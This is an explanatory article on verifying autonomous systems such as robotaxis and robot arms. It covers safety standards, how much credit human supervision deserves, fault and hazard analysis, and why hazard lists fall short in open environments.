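# Verifying autonomous systems that make their own decisions, and why it gets harder outside closed environments

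## What an autonomous system is, and what it means to verify one

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision or control. Driverless taxis are the most familiar kind, but there are also drones that inspect mines and underwater vehicles that follow pipelines. To verify such a system is to determine whether it meets its stated requirements, such as a taxi stopping for pedestrians or a drone keeping its distance from a wall. Computer scientists have studied how to certify software since the late 1980s, and the railway, aviation and medical-equipment industries all have standards for the systems they use. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) reviewed many of these standards and found that most have little or nothing on autonomy.

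Their definition above depends on control, which is narrower than influence. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge definitions* deliberately omit the word "influence", because a driverless car ought to respond to the cars and pedestrians around it. Autonomy also allows some human involvement. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, permits a person outside the vehicle to confirm a manoeuvre proposed by the software while the car is stationary. The car still counts as autonomous because that person may not drive and the software performs the whole driving task. Fisher and colleagues accept, though, that the boundary is not sharp. A robot that plans its own path towards a goal set by a remote controller falls somewhere in between.

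### Automation and autonomy

In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) class a robot in an assembly plant as automated rather than autonomous, even though it may work all day without human intervention. The plant controls the robot's surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict everything it will do, including its decisions. The distinction has little to do with how intelligent the machine is. The assembly robot might be quite sophisticated, and even a very simple machine can behave in complicated ways in a complicated environment.

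Leahy and colleagues, who wrote for a working group of the engineering society IEEE, acknowledge that autonomy has no universally accepted definition. They look for independent decision-making in pursuit of a goal, limited human intervention, and operation in a complex and unpredictable environment. Fisher and colleagues define autonomy only by who decides, so they don't require such an environment. A warehouse robot that plans its own routes inside a sealed building is autonomous by Fisher's definition, but by Leahy's it is closer to automation to the extent that its designers can foresee every route. Fisher's definition is more useful for thinking about evidence because it separates who decides from where the machine operates. One can then ask what happens to a safety argument when the same machine leaves the building.

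*The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) adds that people only partly specify the goals they give these systems, a feature both definitions leave implicit. Someone told to drive from York to London makes the decisions the instruction leaves out along the way, and a machine that takes over the driving has to make them too.

Fisher and colleagues separate the *level* of autonomy, meaning how little a human has to intervene, from its *scope*. They use a seven-step scale for level, adapted from one that the engineering body SAE International publishes for road vehicles. The upper steps differ mainly in what the operator must be ready to do. Under partial autonomy, the operator watches constantly and must step in at once. Under conditional autonomy, the operator may look away but must respond to a request for help. Under high autonomy, the operator can leave the system alone in some circumstances, such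 as within a certain area. Under full autonomy, no one ever has to intervene.

Scope is how much the system decides. A robot vacuum cleaner that schedules its cleaning around the owner's day has greater scope than one that only crosses a room and avoids the furniture, even if both run unattended. Designers often trade scope against level, since a machine with few decisions to make is easier to leave alone. For safety, level determines whether a person is there to catch a mistake, and scope determines how many kinds of mistake there are to look for. A driver-assistance system on a motorway may have wide scope and a modest level, while a robotaxi is high on both. The robotaxi's decisions are also *safety-critical*, the term Fisher and colleagues use for actions whose failure could cause death, serious property damage or damage to the environment.

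### Verification, validation and assurance

Verification checks a system against a requirement, but the requirement itself may be wrong. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an automated air traffic control system that must keep the airspace free of conflicts. The system could meet that requirement by grounding every aircraft, and it would pass verification. *Validation* determines whether the stated requirements are the right ones for the actual use, and should reveal that this one omits the need for aircraft to take off.

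In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) trace such errors to the gap between what people write down and what they meant. Each step from a product idea to a specification, and from a specification to code, rests on assumptions, many of them unspoken. A system can therefore match its specification and still fail at its purpose. Verification compares the code with the specification, both of which engineers can, at least in principle, write out completely. Validation is harder because nobody can write out everything a customer or a city expects of a car.

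*Assurance* is all the evidence and argument that justifies confidence in a system. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (2022) uses "assure" to mean both making the system safe and demonstrating that it is. The demonstration is usually a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) limits the argument to "a given application in a given environment", so a safety case for a delivery robot on a factory floor does not show that the robot is acceptably safe on the pavement outside.

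The word "acceptably" matters in that definition because, according to Poddey and colleagues, no complex system in an open setting will ever be free of risk. Regulators do not demand that one be. Under the European Commission's regulation, a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

*Certification* is when an independent body determines that a system complies with the regulations. Fisher and colleagues stress that this is a legal assessment, not a scientific one, so a certificate can be no better than the rules behind it. For driverless cars, many of those rules are new. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News, 2026). They require vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers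 to keep monitoring and reporting performance after deployment. The legal process is still under way. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) sent the parties to its 1958 vehicle agreement a draft Regulation No. 185 on the approval of automated driving systems, which will count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object.

### Hazards, failure modes and three kinds of evidence

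A *hazard* is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm. A *failure mode* is a particular way in which a component or function can go wrong. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a research workshop, describes a drone inspecting an underground mine, where it has no satellite positioning and may lose its signal. Losing the signal is a failure mode, while flying too close to the rock is a hazard because it could lead to a collision or, in the worst case, a fire or explosion. The engineers' solution was to have the drone retrace its path and land safely when something fails.

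Hazards can also arise when nothing has failed. Farrell and colleagues describe a vision system that detects a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus and concludes that a pedestrian is crossing the road. A car that braked hard for the picture would endanger whoever was behind it, even though every sensor and circuit was working as designed. Such a design limit is called a *functional insufficiency*. The European Commission's regulation uses "functional safety" for hazards from malfunctions and "operational safety" for hazards from missed detections, fog, low sun or foreseeable misuse.

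Evidence that a system avoids its hazards comes in three broad kinds.

The most direct evidence about how an autonomous system behaves comes from tests and operating experience. Engineers run the system on a track, in a simulator or in service, and record what it does. The results cover only what happened. Fisher and colleagues point out that someone certifying a system from logs of its real runs can show that those runs met the requirements, but can't establish anything about possible runs that nobody has yet observed.

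Mathematical proof can cover cases that no one has tried. In *model checking*, a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach and looks for one that breaks a requirement. In *theorem proving*, an engineer derives the requirement from a logical description of the system. Many such proofs have a form that Farrell and colleagues call assumption and guarantee. They show that the system will behave in a certain way if certain things are true of its surroundings, so the guarantee doesn't hold when those assumptions are false.

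The remaining kind is hazard analysis, in which specialists list what can go wrong before deployment, trace each hazard to its possible causes and decide what to do about it. This works well if the list is finite, complete and stable over the system's life, but Fisher and colleagues think these conditions become doubtful in complex environments.

In practice, engineers combine these methods. One group in the workshop report studied a robot arm meant to grab debris in orbit. They wrote 20 requirements, such as avoiding collision and touching the target in the right place, and checked the system with a proof tool, monitors on the running robot, and trials in simulation and on a physical testbed. Combining methods was useful because hardware limits caused problems for some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

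### Closed and open environments

A *closed environment* is a setting whose contents, visitors and conditions are fixed or controlled by design. An *open environment* is one where people, objects and conditions that the designers did not choose can appear. Poddey and colleagues, who call this an "open context", emphasise that the possible interactions are endless, so no description of them is complete, and that new ones keep appearing after the product has gone on sale.

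Most real settings lie somewhere between the extremes, and three questions help to place them.

| System | Who controls what enters? | Do other actors choose freely? | Do conditions stay constant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced factory arm | The plant | No one else is inside the fence | Yes, by design |
| Warehouse fleet | The warehouse operator | Staff do, within site rules | Mostly; stock and layout change |
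| Robotaxi | No single party | Yes: drivers, cyclists, pedestrians | No: weather, roadworks, new street furniture |
| Home-care robot | The household, not the designer | Yes: adults, children, pets | No: each home differs and keeps changing |

The factory arm is the easy case because existing technical guidance for some industrial robot stations assumes that a barrier keeps people out of the danger zone. A warehouse is nearly as orderly, but it usually has people in it. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse, part of an American robotics competition, with a floor robot, a robot hanging from an overhead gantry and four automated guided vehicles. The safety property that researchers chose to monitor was the distance between the gantry robot and the human operator, the only actor whose movements engineers had not programmed.

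It is arguable whether the robotaxi or the home-care robot belongs at the far end. A house is more enclosed than a street, but the designers of a care robot will never see most of the houses it works in, and the robot is meant to work in close contact with people. Leahy and colleagues observe that roads are relatively structured, with lanes and markings that look much the same from one street to the next. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire study a robot butler in a house fitted with sensors that report on the rooms and their occupants, which makes it a more controlled place than most homes. Even there, users can combine the robot's existing behaviours into new ones, so the household may end up with a different system from the one engineers verified.

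According to Farrell and colleagues, the clearest successes so far come from closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can limit tasks and interactions tightly enough to make a rigorous case. Many systems described as "real-world" also operate in enclosed settings. The workshop's example of a solar-farm maintenance robot uses real hardware at a real kind of site, but the site is enclosed and human interaction is not a primary concern. Enclosing the site is often a sensible engineering choice, but the resulting evidence does not automatically apply to open sites.

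For vehicles, the conditions that designers built a system to work in, such as place, weather, time of day and road type, are formally called its *operational design domain*, or ODD. A car's ODD might be certain city streets in dry weather, or a motorway in slow traffic. The standard *Road Vehicles* has designers describe both static and dynamic attributes, and it treats the ODD of a car at the highest level of automation as unlimited. Leahy and colleagues think the idea would be valuable for other machines too, but homes vary in ways that a vocabulary made for roads does not capture.

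An ODD narrows an environment but does not close it. A company that keeps its cars to forty chosen streets in dry daylight doesn't have to worry about snow or darkness, but it still can't control who steps off the kerb. Poddey and colleagues therefore describe the ODD of a vehicle on public roads as itself an open context. Narrowing the ODD is still a safety measure in its own right.

The case for treating autonomous systems differently rests on two claims. First, a system needs more evidence when no human is there to catch a bad decision before it takes effect. Second, open environments and changing software limit the evidence available before deployment, because tests, proofs and hazard lists all refer to conditions and a version of the program that may not last. Either problem can occur without the other. A robotaxi faces both, but a supervised car on a city street faces only the second,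 and an unsupervised machine with fixed software behind a fence faces only the first.

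## Why more evidence is needed when no human makes or checks the decision

Safety engineers seldom have to show that a machine is safe by itself. The safety case for a crane or an airliner relies partly on an operator who notices when something is going wrong, recovers from it and knows when to set a rule aside. Without an operator, the safety case depends entirely on the machine's own decisions, including how it handles legal and social duties that used to fall to the operator. In a fleet, every vehicle runs the same decision rule and will repeat the same mistake. These are reasons to require more evidence for an unsupervised system than for a supervised one doing the same job.

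### Credit for the driver

The credit given for human intervention is easiest to see in ISO 26262, the international standard on failures of cars' electrical and electronic systems. Analysts rate each hazard for severity (how badly it could hurt someone), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where it matters) and *controllability* (how well the people involved could avoid the harm by reacting in time). Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements. Hazards rated below A need only ordinary quality management.

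A hazard that could kill someone in everyday driving is rated B if it is "simply controllable", C if it is "normally controllable" and D if it is difficult or impossible to control. The possible injury is the same in all three cases, so B and C are lower ratings only because the driver is expected to be able to control the hazard.

*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to software that steers a car to keep it in its lane. It considers five hazards, such as the system steering too little or cutting out unexpectedly. Four of them were rated B with an attentive driver and rose to D with no driver. The fifth, in which the system steers too hard and takes the car out of its lane, was rated D with or without a driver, because the standard reserves that rating for dangers that even an attentive driver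 would struggle to control.

ISO 26262 gave no clear guidance on rating a car without a driver. The worst case was assumed, partly because some designs have no steering wheel or pedals, and partly because no rule required manufacturers to fit a backup system that could take over.

Removing the driver also changes what counts as a safe response to a fault. If the power-steering motor fails in an ordinary car, the system can gradually stop assisting, turn on a warning light and leave the driver to steer. Brewer and colleagues point out that this may no longer be safe once software does the steering, unless something else, such as braking some wheels harder than others, can keep the car on course. Verification therefore requires stronger evidence about the steering and brakes as well as the decision-making software.

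Without a driver, a safety assessment can still give some of the credit for other ways of avoiding harm. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the driver's reaction with the car's fallback, which is what the car does when it can no longer carry on safely. The fallback would be rated on how reliably the car completes it before a fault causes harm. The shoulder may be blocked when a car needs to pull over, so the paper calls for evidence from particular road conditions as well as from the design. It also proposes measuring how well pedestrians and other drivers can anticipate the car's movements, since they can still get out of its way. Both measures are still proposals, and they would need tests that a manufacturer could largely skip while it relied on a driver.

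### Duties that pass to the machine

Avoiding crashes is only part of what a driver does. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) list four jobs that human drivers have always been responsible for: handling whatever happens on the road, staying within the vehicle's limits, fitting in with other road users, and keeping to legal and ethical constraints.

The need to keep a system within its operating limits is easy to overlook. A safety case for an aircraft can leave out extreme weather because the pilot is expected not to fly in it. With nobody on board, the aircraft itself has to detect extreme weather and stay on the ground, or respond sensibly if a storm arrives mid-flight.

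It is even harder to write down what a car must do to fit in. Koopman and Widen give the example of a driver who sees a large building on fire a few blocks ahead and takes another route to stay out of the way. A robotaxi that drives on might not hit anything, but it could hold up the fire engines. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. None of these cases definitively led to an injury. Often the car had stopped because it couldn't handle the situation safely, which may prevent a collision but delay an ambulance.

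Leahy and colleagues explain why verification should now include legal and ethical duties. Engineers used to deal with these at design time and rarely checked a system's behaviour against them. Once the system makes its own decisions, whether it obeys the law depends on those decisions, so engineers have to turn these duties into checkable requirements on its behaviour. We expect people to act "reasonably", but Leahy and colleagues think it is very difficult to specify what that means for a machine.

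A reasonable driver also breaks rules occasionally. Fisher and colleagues consider it a good decision to drive briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. They trace this kind of judgement back to the earliest tools. Someone who used a hammer for building knew not to use it as a weapon, but also knew when a threat to the family might justify an exception. Because a driverless car has to make such judgements itself, its safety case must cover the exceptions that a hammer's safety case can leave to the user.

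The designers also cannot settle every question by counting injuries. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. Many people would object to it, and a single accident rate would not show the increase in pedestrian deaths.

### How much better the machine has to be

Suppose a car makes one hazardous decision in every 10,000 hours of driving, and a supervisor catches 99% of them. One in a hundred gets through, which gives one harmful event per million hours. In general, the rate of harmful events is *h*(1 − *c*), where *h* is the rate of hazardous decisions and *c* is the share that the supervisor catches. With no supervisor *c* is zero, so the car has to make hazardous decisions 100 times less often to achieve the same result. (Showing a rate that low also takes far more test driving.)

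This assumes that the supervisor is equally good at catching every kind of mistake. That seems unlikely, because fog and low sun impair both human vision and cameras. Suppose 10 of every 100 hazardous decisions happen in such conditions, and the supervisor catches only half of those but still catches 99% of the other 90. The supervisor then misses nearly six of the 100 instead of one.

Then suppose engineers fix all 90 of the easier mistakes. The machine now makes a tenth as many mistakes, but the supervised system hardly improves, because the supervisor was already catching almost all of the ones the engineers fixed.

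| | Hazardous decisions per million hours | Harmful events per million hours, with supervisor | Reduction due to supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor catches 99% of all mistakes | 100 | 1 | 100 times |
| Supervisor misses half of the 10 hard cases | 100 | 5.9 | 17 times |
| Same supervisor, after engineers fix the easier mistakes | 10 | 5 | 2 times |

The numbers are invented, but the credit will shrink whenever people and machines find the same cases hard. This complicates the argument that a system needs more evidence when no human checks its decisions. If the improved machine loses its supervisor, harmful events only double, from 5 to 10 per million hours, so it would need to become twice as good to make up for the loss, not 100 times as good.

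That is a reason to distrust the supervised system, though, not to trust the unsupervised one. If the target is one harmful event per million hours, the improved machine must become ten times better before it can drive alone, and five times better even with the supervisor watching. The figure of 100 is right only if someone has measured the 99% on the mistakes this machine makes.

### One decision rule in every vehicle

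Suppose that one driver in a hundred habitually passes stopped school buses. Among 2,895 drivers, about 29 would do it. Now suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the software shared by a fleet of 2,895 cars has the same habit. The expected number of offending cars is still about 29, but the actual number will be either zero or all 2,895. The fleet size comes from a real case. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo robotaxis over their behaviour around school buses, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

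The evidence for the software has to be better than the evidence for any one driver, because a mistaken judgement about the software puts thousands of bad drivers on the road instead of one. This is true even if the fleet and the human drivers perform equally well on average.

Shared software can also repeat a common driving habit in every vehicle that runs it. Many people roll slowly through stop signs, and Koopman and Widen cite a recall of a driving system that its manufacturer had programmed to do the same at up to 5.6 miles per hour. They suggest that even if rolling stops reduced rear-end collisions, people would still consider the system unreasonably risky because it automates breaking the law.

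Vehicles that depend on the same outside service can fail together too. In San Francisco, a line of robotaxis stopped, reportedly because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the mobile phone network. Human drivers would have kept going without a signal. Koopman and Widen wonder what would happen after an earthquake, when the streets most need to be clear.

A major advantage of a shared rule is that one good correction can reach every car, whereas no one can retrain 2,895 human drivers overnight. But the corrected software needs its own evidence.

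### How well people supervise machines

Research on people who monitor automation gives reasons to doubt that a human supervisor is a reliable safeguard, as the argument so far has assumed. People perform worst when a task demands too much or too little of them, and watching a machine that almost never fails demands very little. Brewer and colleagues reviewed simulator experiments in which drivers took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake after less than an hour of automated driving. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels 24 to 46 metres in that time. Other studies they cite suggest that a driver may need about 10 seconds to refocus on the road, during which the car would travel about 300 metres.

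The problem also arises before anything goes wrong. Most people driving manually respond to a hazard as it develops. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* is a simulator study of cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver watches. Drivers in these cars made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than when they drove themselves, and had less time left before a collision.

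People supervising an automated car can fail to intervene even when they are watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports test-track experiments in which people supervised a highly reliable automated car for half an hour. The car in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 (28%) still crashed while looking straight at the object. They saw it and apparently expected the car to avoid it.

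A supervisor with that record would cut harmful events by a factor of about 3.6, far short of 100. The experiment shows that a supervisor can fail because the machine has performed so well until then. The catch rate *c* may therefore fall as the machine improves, even without fog. Each driver faced one well-hidden surprise, so the experiment doesn't measure an everyday catch rate.

In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people supervise an automated car in a city simulator on five separate drives to study how their behaviour changed over time. A monitoring system warned drivers who looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in any thirty. The drivers still responded so badly when the automation failed without warning that Nkusi and colleagues called their behaviour alarming.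 In one of the two studies, the car sometimes announced that it had reached a limit and asked the driver to take over. These requests helped keep drivers watching and improved their interventions.

Simulator studies are limited because participants are in no danger. Nkusi and colleagues had also asked their participants to make the journey as comfortable as possible, with a tablet and a quiz within reach. Trained safety drivers may do better than members of the public. But these results are all consistent with the test-track crashes, which involved real cars.

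The first premise needs qualifying because safety cases often give human oversight more credit than it deserves. Brewer and colleagues therefore gave a car with an inattentive driver the same rating as a car with no driver, a D for all five hazards. By this reasoning, many supervised systems also need the additional evidence, and unsupervised systems still need as much as before.

Koopman and Widen mention the "moral crumple zone", in which an operator can be blamed for an accident they could never realistically have prevented. This shields the system and its makers.

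### A school bus in Austin

Some driverless cars can request remote assistance, meaning information or advice from a person elsewhere, in uncertain situations. This human involvement can also go wrong, as it did in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, described the event in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

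On a clear, dry morning, an unoccupied Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, and Texas law required traffic to stop. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five passenger vehicles also passed the bus, and no one crashed.

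On this account, the car behaved correctly until it asked for help. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause, so it was unclear how much of the fault lay with the agent, with the question or with how the software used the answer. Either way, the supervisor calculation above was incomplete, because it assumed that a human check could only remove mistakes, when people can also overrule good decisions.

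Suppose a car requests help once every ten hours, and one answer in a thousand turns a safe decision into a hazardous one. That adds one hazardous decision per 10,000 hours, as many as the car in the earlier example made by itself. A company that claims remote assistance makes its cars safer should therefore measure how often its agents make things worse as well as how often they help. The agents' job is also harder than a driver's in some ways, because they join in the middle of a situation and answer whatever question the car sends.

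### Why the car did it

A system's actions are often hard to interpret without evidence of why it took them. A record that showed only the Waymo car passing the bus would suggest that its software couldn't recognise a school bus. The exchange with the agent suggests a different problem, which would need a different repair.

Fisher and colleagues illustrate this with two cars that break the speed limit. One has a false belief about the limit. The other knows the limit but speeds up briefly because it judges that to be the best way to avoid an accident. A speed camera would record the same thing for both. Under German law as it stood when Fisher and colleagues wrote, both would have been in the wrong, because a driver could not exceed the limit even to save a life. Engineers still need to know each car's reasons, because the reasons determine what, if anything, to correct. The car with the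 false belief will probably speed again wherever it makes the same error, emergency or not, so engineers should look at its map or its reading of road signs. If anything needs correcting in the other car, it is the priority it gives to avoiding a crash over obeying the limit.

Fisher (2021) notes in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that designers can check an automatic system's fixed activities one by one. An autonomous system, however, acts on its assessment of the situation at the time, and it may do the right thing for a bad reason. A car that stops at a crossing because it misclassified a shadow as a pedestrian passes a test of its behaviour, but it may not stop for the next pedestrian. Fisher therefore argues that verification should cover the decision-making process as well as the behaviour.

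A long enough record in stable conditions might justify trusting a machine without knowing its reasons, just as we trust plenty of drivers without knowing much about how they think. Reasons become important when the record is short or conditions are about to change, because they help predict what the system will do in cases nobody has seen. But they can be hard to get. A neural network that maps camera images straight to steering commands may contain nothing that an engineer could identify as a belief about the speed limit. Fisher proposes using learned components for tasks such as recognising patterns, and leaving the decisions to a separate program with explicit beliefs and goals. Engineers can then try to prove things about that program.

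### The driving test

It can seem unfair to ask for more evidence from a machine that could pass the same driving test as people. People get a licence after a short test, and some go on to drive badly. At least five vehicles besides the Waymo car passed that school bus in Austin, presumably with people driving, and Koopman and Widen acknowledge that humans make every kind of mistake they list for robotaxis.

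A driving test can be short because the examiner already knows a lot about the candidate. The candidate has spent roughly sixteen years or more learning how people, dogs and bicycles behave, and wants to stay alive. If the candidate handles one busy junction well, the examiner can reasonably expect decent performance at others, because millions of earlier candidates had much the same abilities. Examiners have no such background knowledge about new software. For example, they can assume that a human candidate will recognise a road worker as a person, but Koopman and Widen warn that a system trained on too few images of people in yellow clothing might not.

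A licence also covers one driver, who can lose it, whereas approval of a driving system covers every car that runs it.

The objection is a good argument against a different claim, that machines must be far safer than people before they are allowed on the road. How much harm to accept and how much evidence to require are separate questions. Under the United Nations rules of June 2026, the minimum standard is a competent human driver. A regulator could adopt that standard and still require much more than a driving test as evidence that a robotaxi meets it.

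The disagreement is about how well test results carry over to new situations. If researchers could show that software that passes a manageable set of tests can also handle cases outside it, as most people can, there would be much less reason to treat machines differently, though researchers would still have to account for the size of the fleet.

### Vacuum cleaners

Autonomy alone doesn't create the need for evidence. A robot vacuum cleaner makes its own decisions, and nobody asks for a safety case. A person who checks a system's decisions is credited with preventing harm, and a person watching a vacuum cleaner has very little harm to prevent. For cars, ISO 26262 similarly accepts ordinary quality management for a hazard that could cause only light or moderate injuries in a situation that cars seldom meet, even if nobody could control the hazard.

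How much evidence is needed depends on the harm that the decisions could do, which isn't always obvious from the machine. A robotaxi that stops in the road can block a fire engine, even though stopping seems about the most harmless thing it can do. A developer who wants to settle for less evidence because the stakes are low first has to work out everything that the system's decisions could affect, which is much easier in a living room than on a public street.

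## Listing failures in advance, and why open environments defeat the list

The methods that engineers use to list hazards before deployment are mostly older than autonomous systems, and they work very well in closed environments.

### How engineers make the list

*Failure mode and effects analysis*, which the US military adopted in the late 1940s, works upwards from a machine's parts. For each part, engineers ask how it could fail, what that would do to the rest of the machine and whether anyone would notice. Many teams score each failure from 1 to 10 for frequency, severity and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. A safety switch that rarely sticks (2), could kill someone when it does (10) and gives no sign of it (9) scores 180. A warning lamp that often burns out (7), matters little (2) and is easy to spot (1) scores 14.

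A *fault tree* works downwards from the harm. Engineers write "the arm hits a person" at the top and ask what could cause it. Some causes are enough by themselves, while others do harm only in combination. The engineers then ask the same question about each cause, until they reach individual parts and human actions. If they know how often each of these goes wrong, they can calculate how often to expect the accident.

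Both methods are best at finding things that break, but accidents also happen when every part works. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, therefore focuses on commands. Engineers decide which losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe: the controller fails to give it when it is needed, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too briefly. Finally, they ask what could lead a controller to do that, such as wrong information about whether someone is in the way.

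*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2020) suggests combining STPA with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which examines how ordinary variations in several activities can together cause an accident. It also advises engineers to start with the whole transport service, including roadside sensors and cloud computing, rather than with the car's parts.

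### A robot arm behind a fence

A robot arm moves metal castings inside a steel fence. The fence has one gate with an interlock, a switch that cuts the arm's power when someone opens the gate. A short analysis might list these failures.

| What could go wrong | Possible harm | Protection | Method likely to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone opens the gate while the arm is moving | Arm hits the person | Interlock cuts the power | Fault tree |
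| The interlock switch sticks | Arm keeps moving with the gate open | A second switch, and a stop if the two disagree | Failure mode and effects analysis |
| The arm coasts after losing power | Arm hits someone who enters quickly | Brakes, and a gate far enough from the arm | Failure mode and effects analysis |
| The gripper lets go of a casting | Casting flies out of the cell | A gripper that stays shut without power, and a fence strong enough to stop a casting | Failure mode and effects analysis |
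| A worker restarts the arm with a colleague inside | Arm hits the colleague | A restart button with a view of the whole cell, and a padlock that each person inside controls | STPA |

The engineers can also estimate the risk. Suppose someone opens the gate while the arm is moving once every 1,000 hours, and the interlock fails one time in 100,000. The arm will then keep moving with the gate open once every 100 million hours. Two cheaper switches could be even more reliable. If each fails one time in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both will fail only one time in a million. But the failures are not independent if a worker tapes down both switches to save time. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against assuming independence when a self-driving car relies on several different components to back each other up.

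The list is short because of the fence. The engineers didn't have to list everything a person might do near the robot arm, such as reaching for a dropped glove, running after a child or fainting, because all that matters is whether someone is inside the fence while the arm has power. The list is only nearly complete, because people can climb fences, but an inspector can walk around the cell and look for ways in.

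If the same arm makes coffee on a café counter with no fence, its motors and switches can still fail in the same ways. But the engineers also have to consider a customer who reaches for the cup early, a scarf that catches in the gripper and a toddler sitting on the counter. They can keep adding rows, but they have no obvious way to tell when the list is complete.

### A short list of commands and a long list of circumstances

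Fisher and colleagues write that the usual approach to certification assumes that the potential hazards are finite, that engineers can identify all of them beforehand, and that they will not change over the system's life. Changes in the software can violate the last assumption, but the list of hazards can also be incomplete from the start.

Whether the hazards are finite depends on how engineers describe them. Suppose a robotaxi has four commands: steer, accelerate, brake and pull over. Each can be unsafe in STPA's four ways, so the analysis has 16 entries. One entry would be "the car fails to brake when it should". It covers a child in the road, a flood, a closed lane and a bus picking up students, so in a sense the team has listed all of these hazards. But the team can't build or test anything from that entry until it has worked out when the car should brake, and nobody has a complete list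 of those circumstances.

Circumstances can also combine, and a list of 100 has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible sets of three. Most combinations will be harmless or impossible, but a car that handles two problems separately may still mishandle them when they occur together.

In practice, a finite number of hazards is just as troublesome as an infinite number if most of them are too rare for anyone to come across before deployment.

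### Ten common hazards or a thousand rare ones

Imagine two cities. In the first, a car can't handle ten types of hazard, and it meets each one once per million miles on average. In the second, it can't handle 1,000 types, and it meets each one once per 100 million miles. The two cities are equally dangerous, since in both the car meets a hazard it can't handle once every 100,000 miles.

A company now drives 10 million test miles in each city and fixes every type of hazard it meets. If encounters happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of missing a particular type is *e*^(−*λm*), where *λ* is the rate per mile and *m* is the number of miles. In the first city, the company expects to meet each type ten times, so the chance of missing one is *e*^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. In the second, it expects 0.1 encounters with each type, so the chance of missing one is *e*^(−0.1), or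 90.5%, and it will find about 95 of the 1,000 types.

| Test miles | First city: types found | First city: remaining hazards, once per | Second city: types found | Second city: remaining hazards, once per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63% | 272,000 miles | 1% | 101,000 miles |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 2.2 billion miles | 9.5% | 111,000 miles |
| 100 million | Practically all | Practically never | 63% | 272,000 miles |
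| 1 billion | Practically all | Practically never | 99.995% | 2.2 billion miles |

After 10 million miles, the first city is almost free of the original hazards. In the second, the company has made about 95 successful repairs, but the car still meets a hazard it can't handle once every 111,000 miles, almost as often as at the start. The company needs 100 times as much driving there to make the same progress as in the first city. *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (Koopman, 2018) makes a similar argument about self-driving cars.

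This calculation assumes that every repair works and breaks nothing else, which is optimistic. It also assumes that each repair helps with only one type of hazard. That is pessimistic, because teaching a car to avoid moose may well help it avoid deer. Real cities contain both common and rare hazards, so testing should improve safety quickly at first and then more slowly. The danger left at that point depends on how much of it came from rare hazards to begin with.

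### Estimating what has not turned up yet

A company can tell which city it is in by how often the same hazards recur. The total number of dangerous encounters doesn't help, because the company would expect 100 in either city. In the first city, the same ten hazards turn up about ten times each, while in the second nearly every encounter is a new type.

The *Good-Turing estimate* turns this into a number. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking during the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a type nobody has seen:

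chance that the next encounter is new ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

Here *N* is the number of encounters so far and *N*₁ is the number of types that have turned up exactly once. In the second city, the company should have about 90 such types among its 100 encounters, so it would correctly estimate a 90% chance that the next encounter will be of a new type. In the first city, almost certainly no type will have turned up only once, and the estimate will be close to zero.

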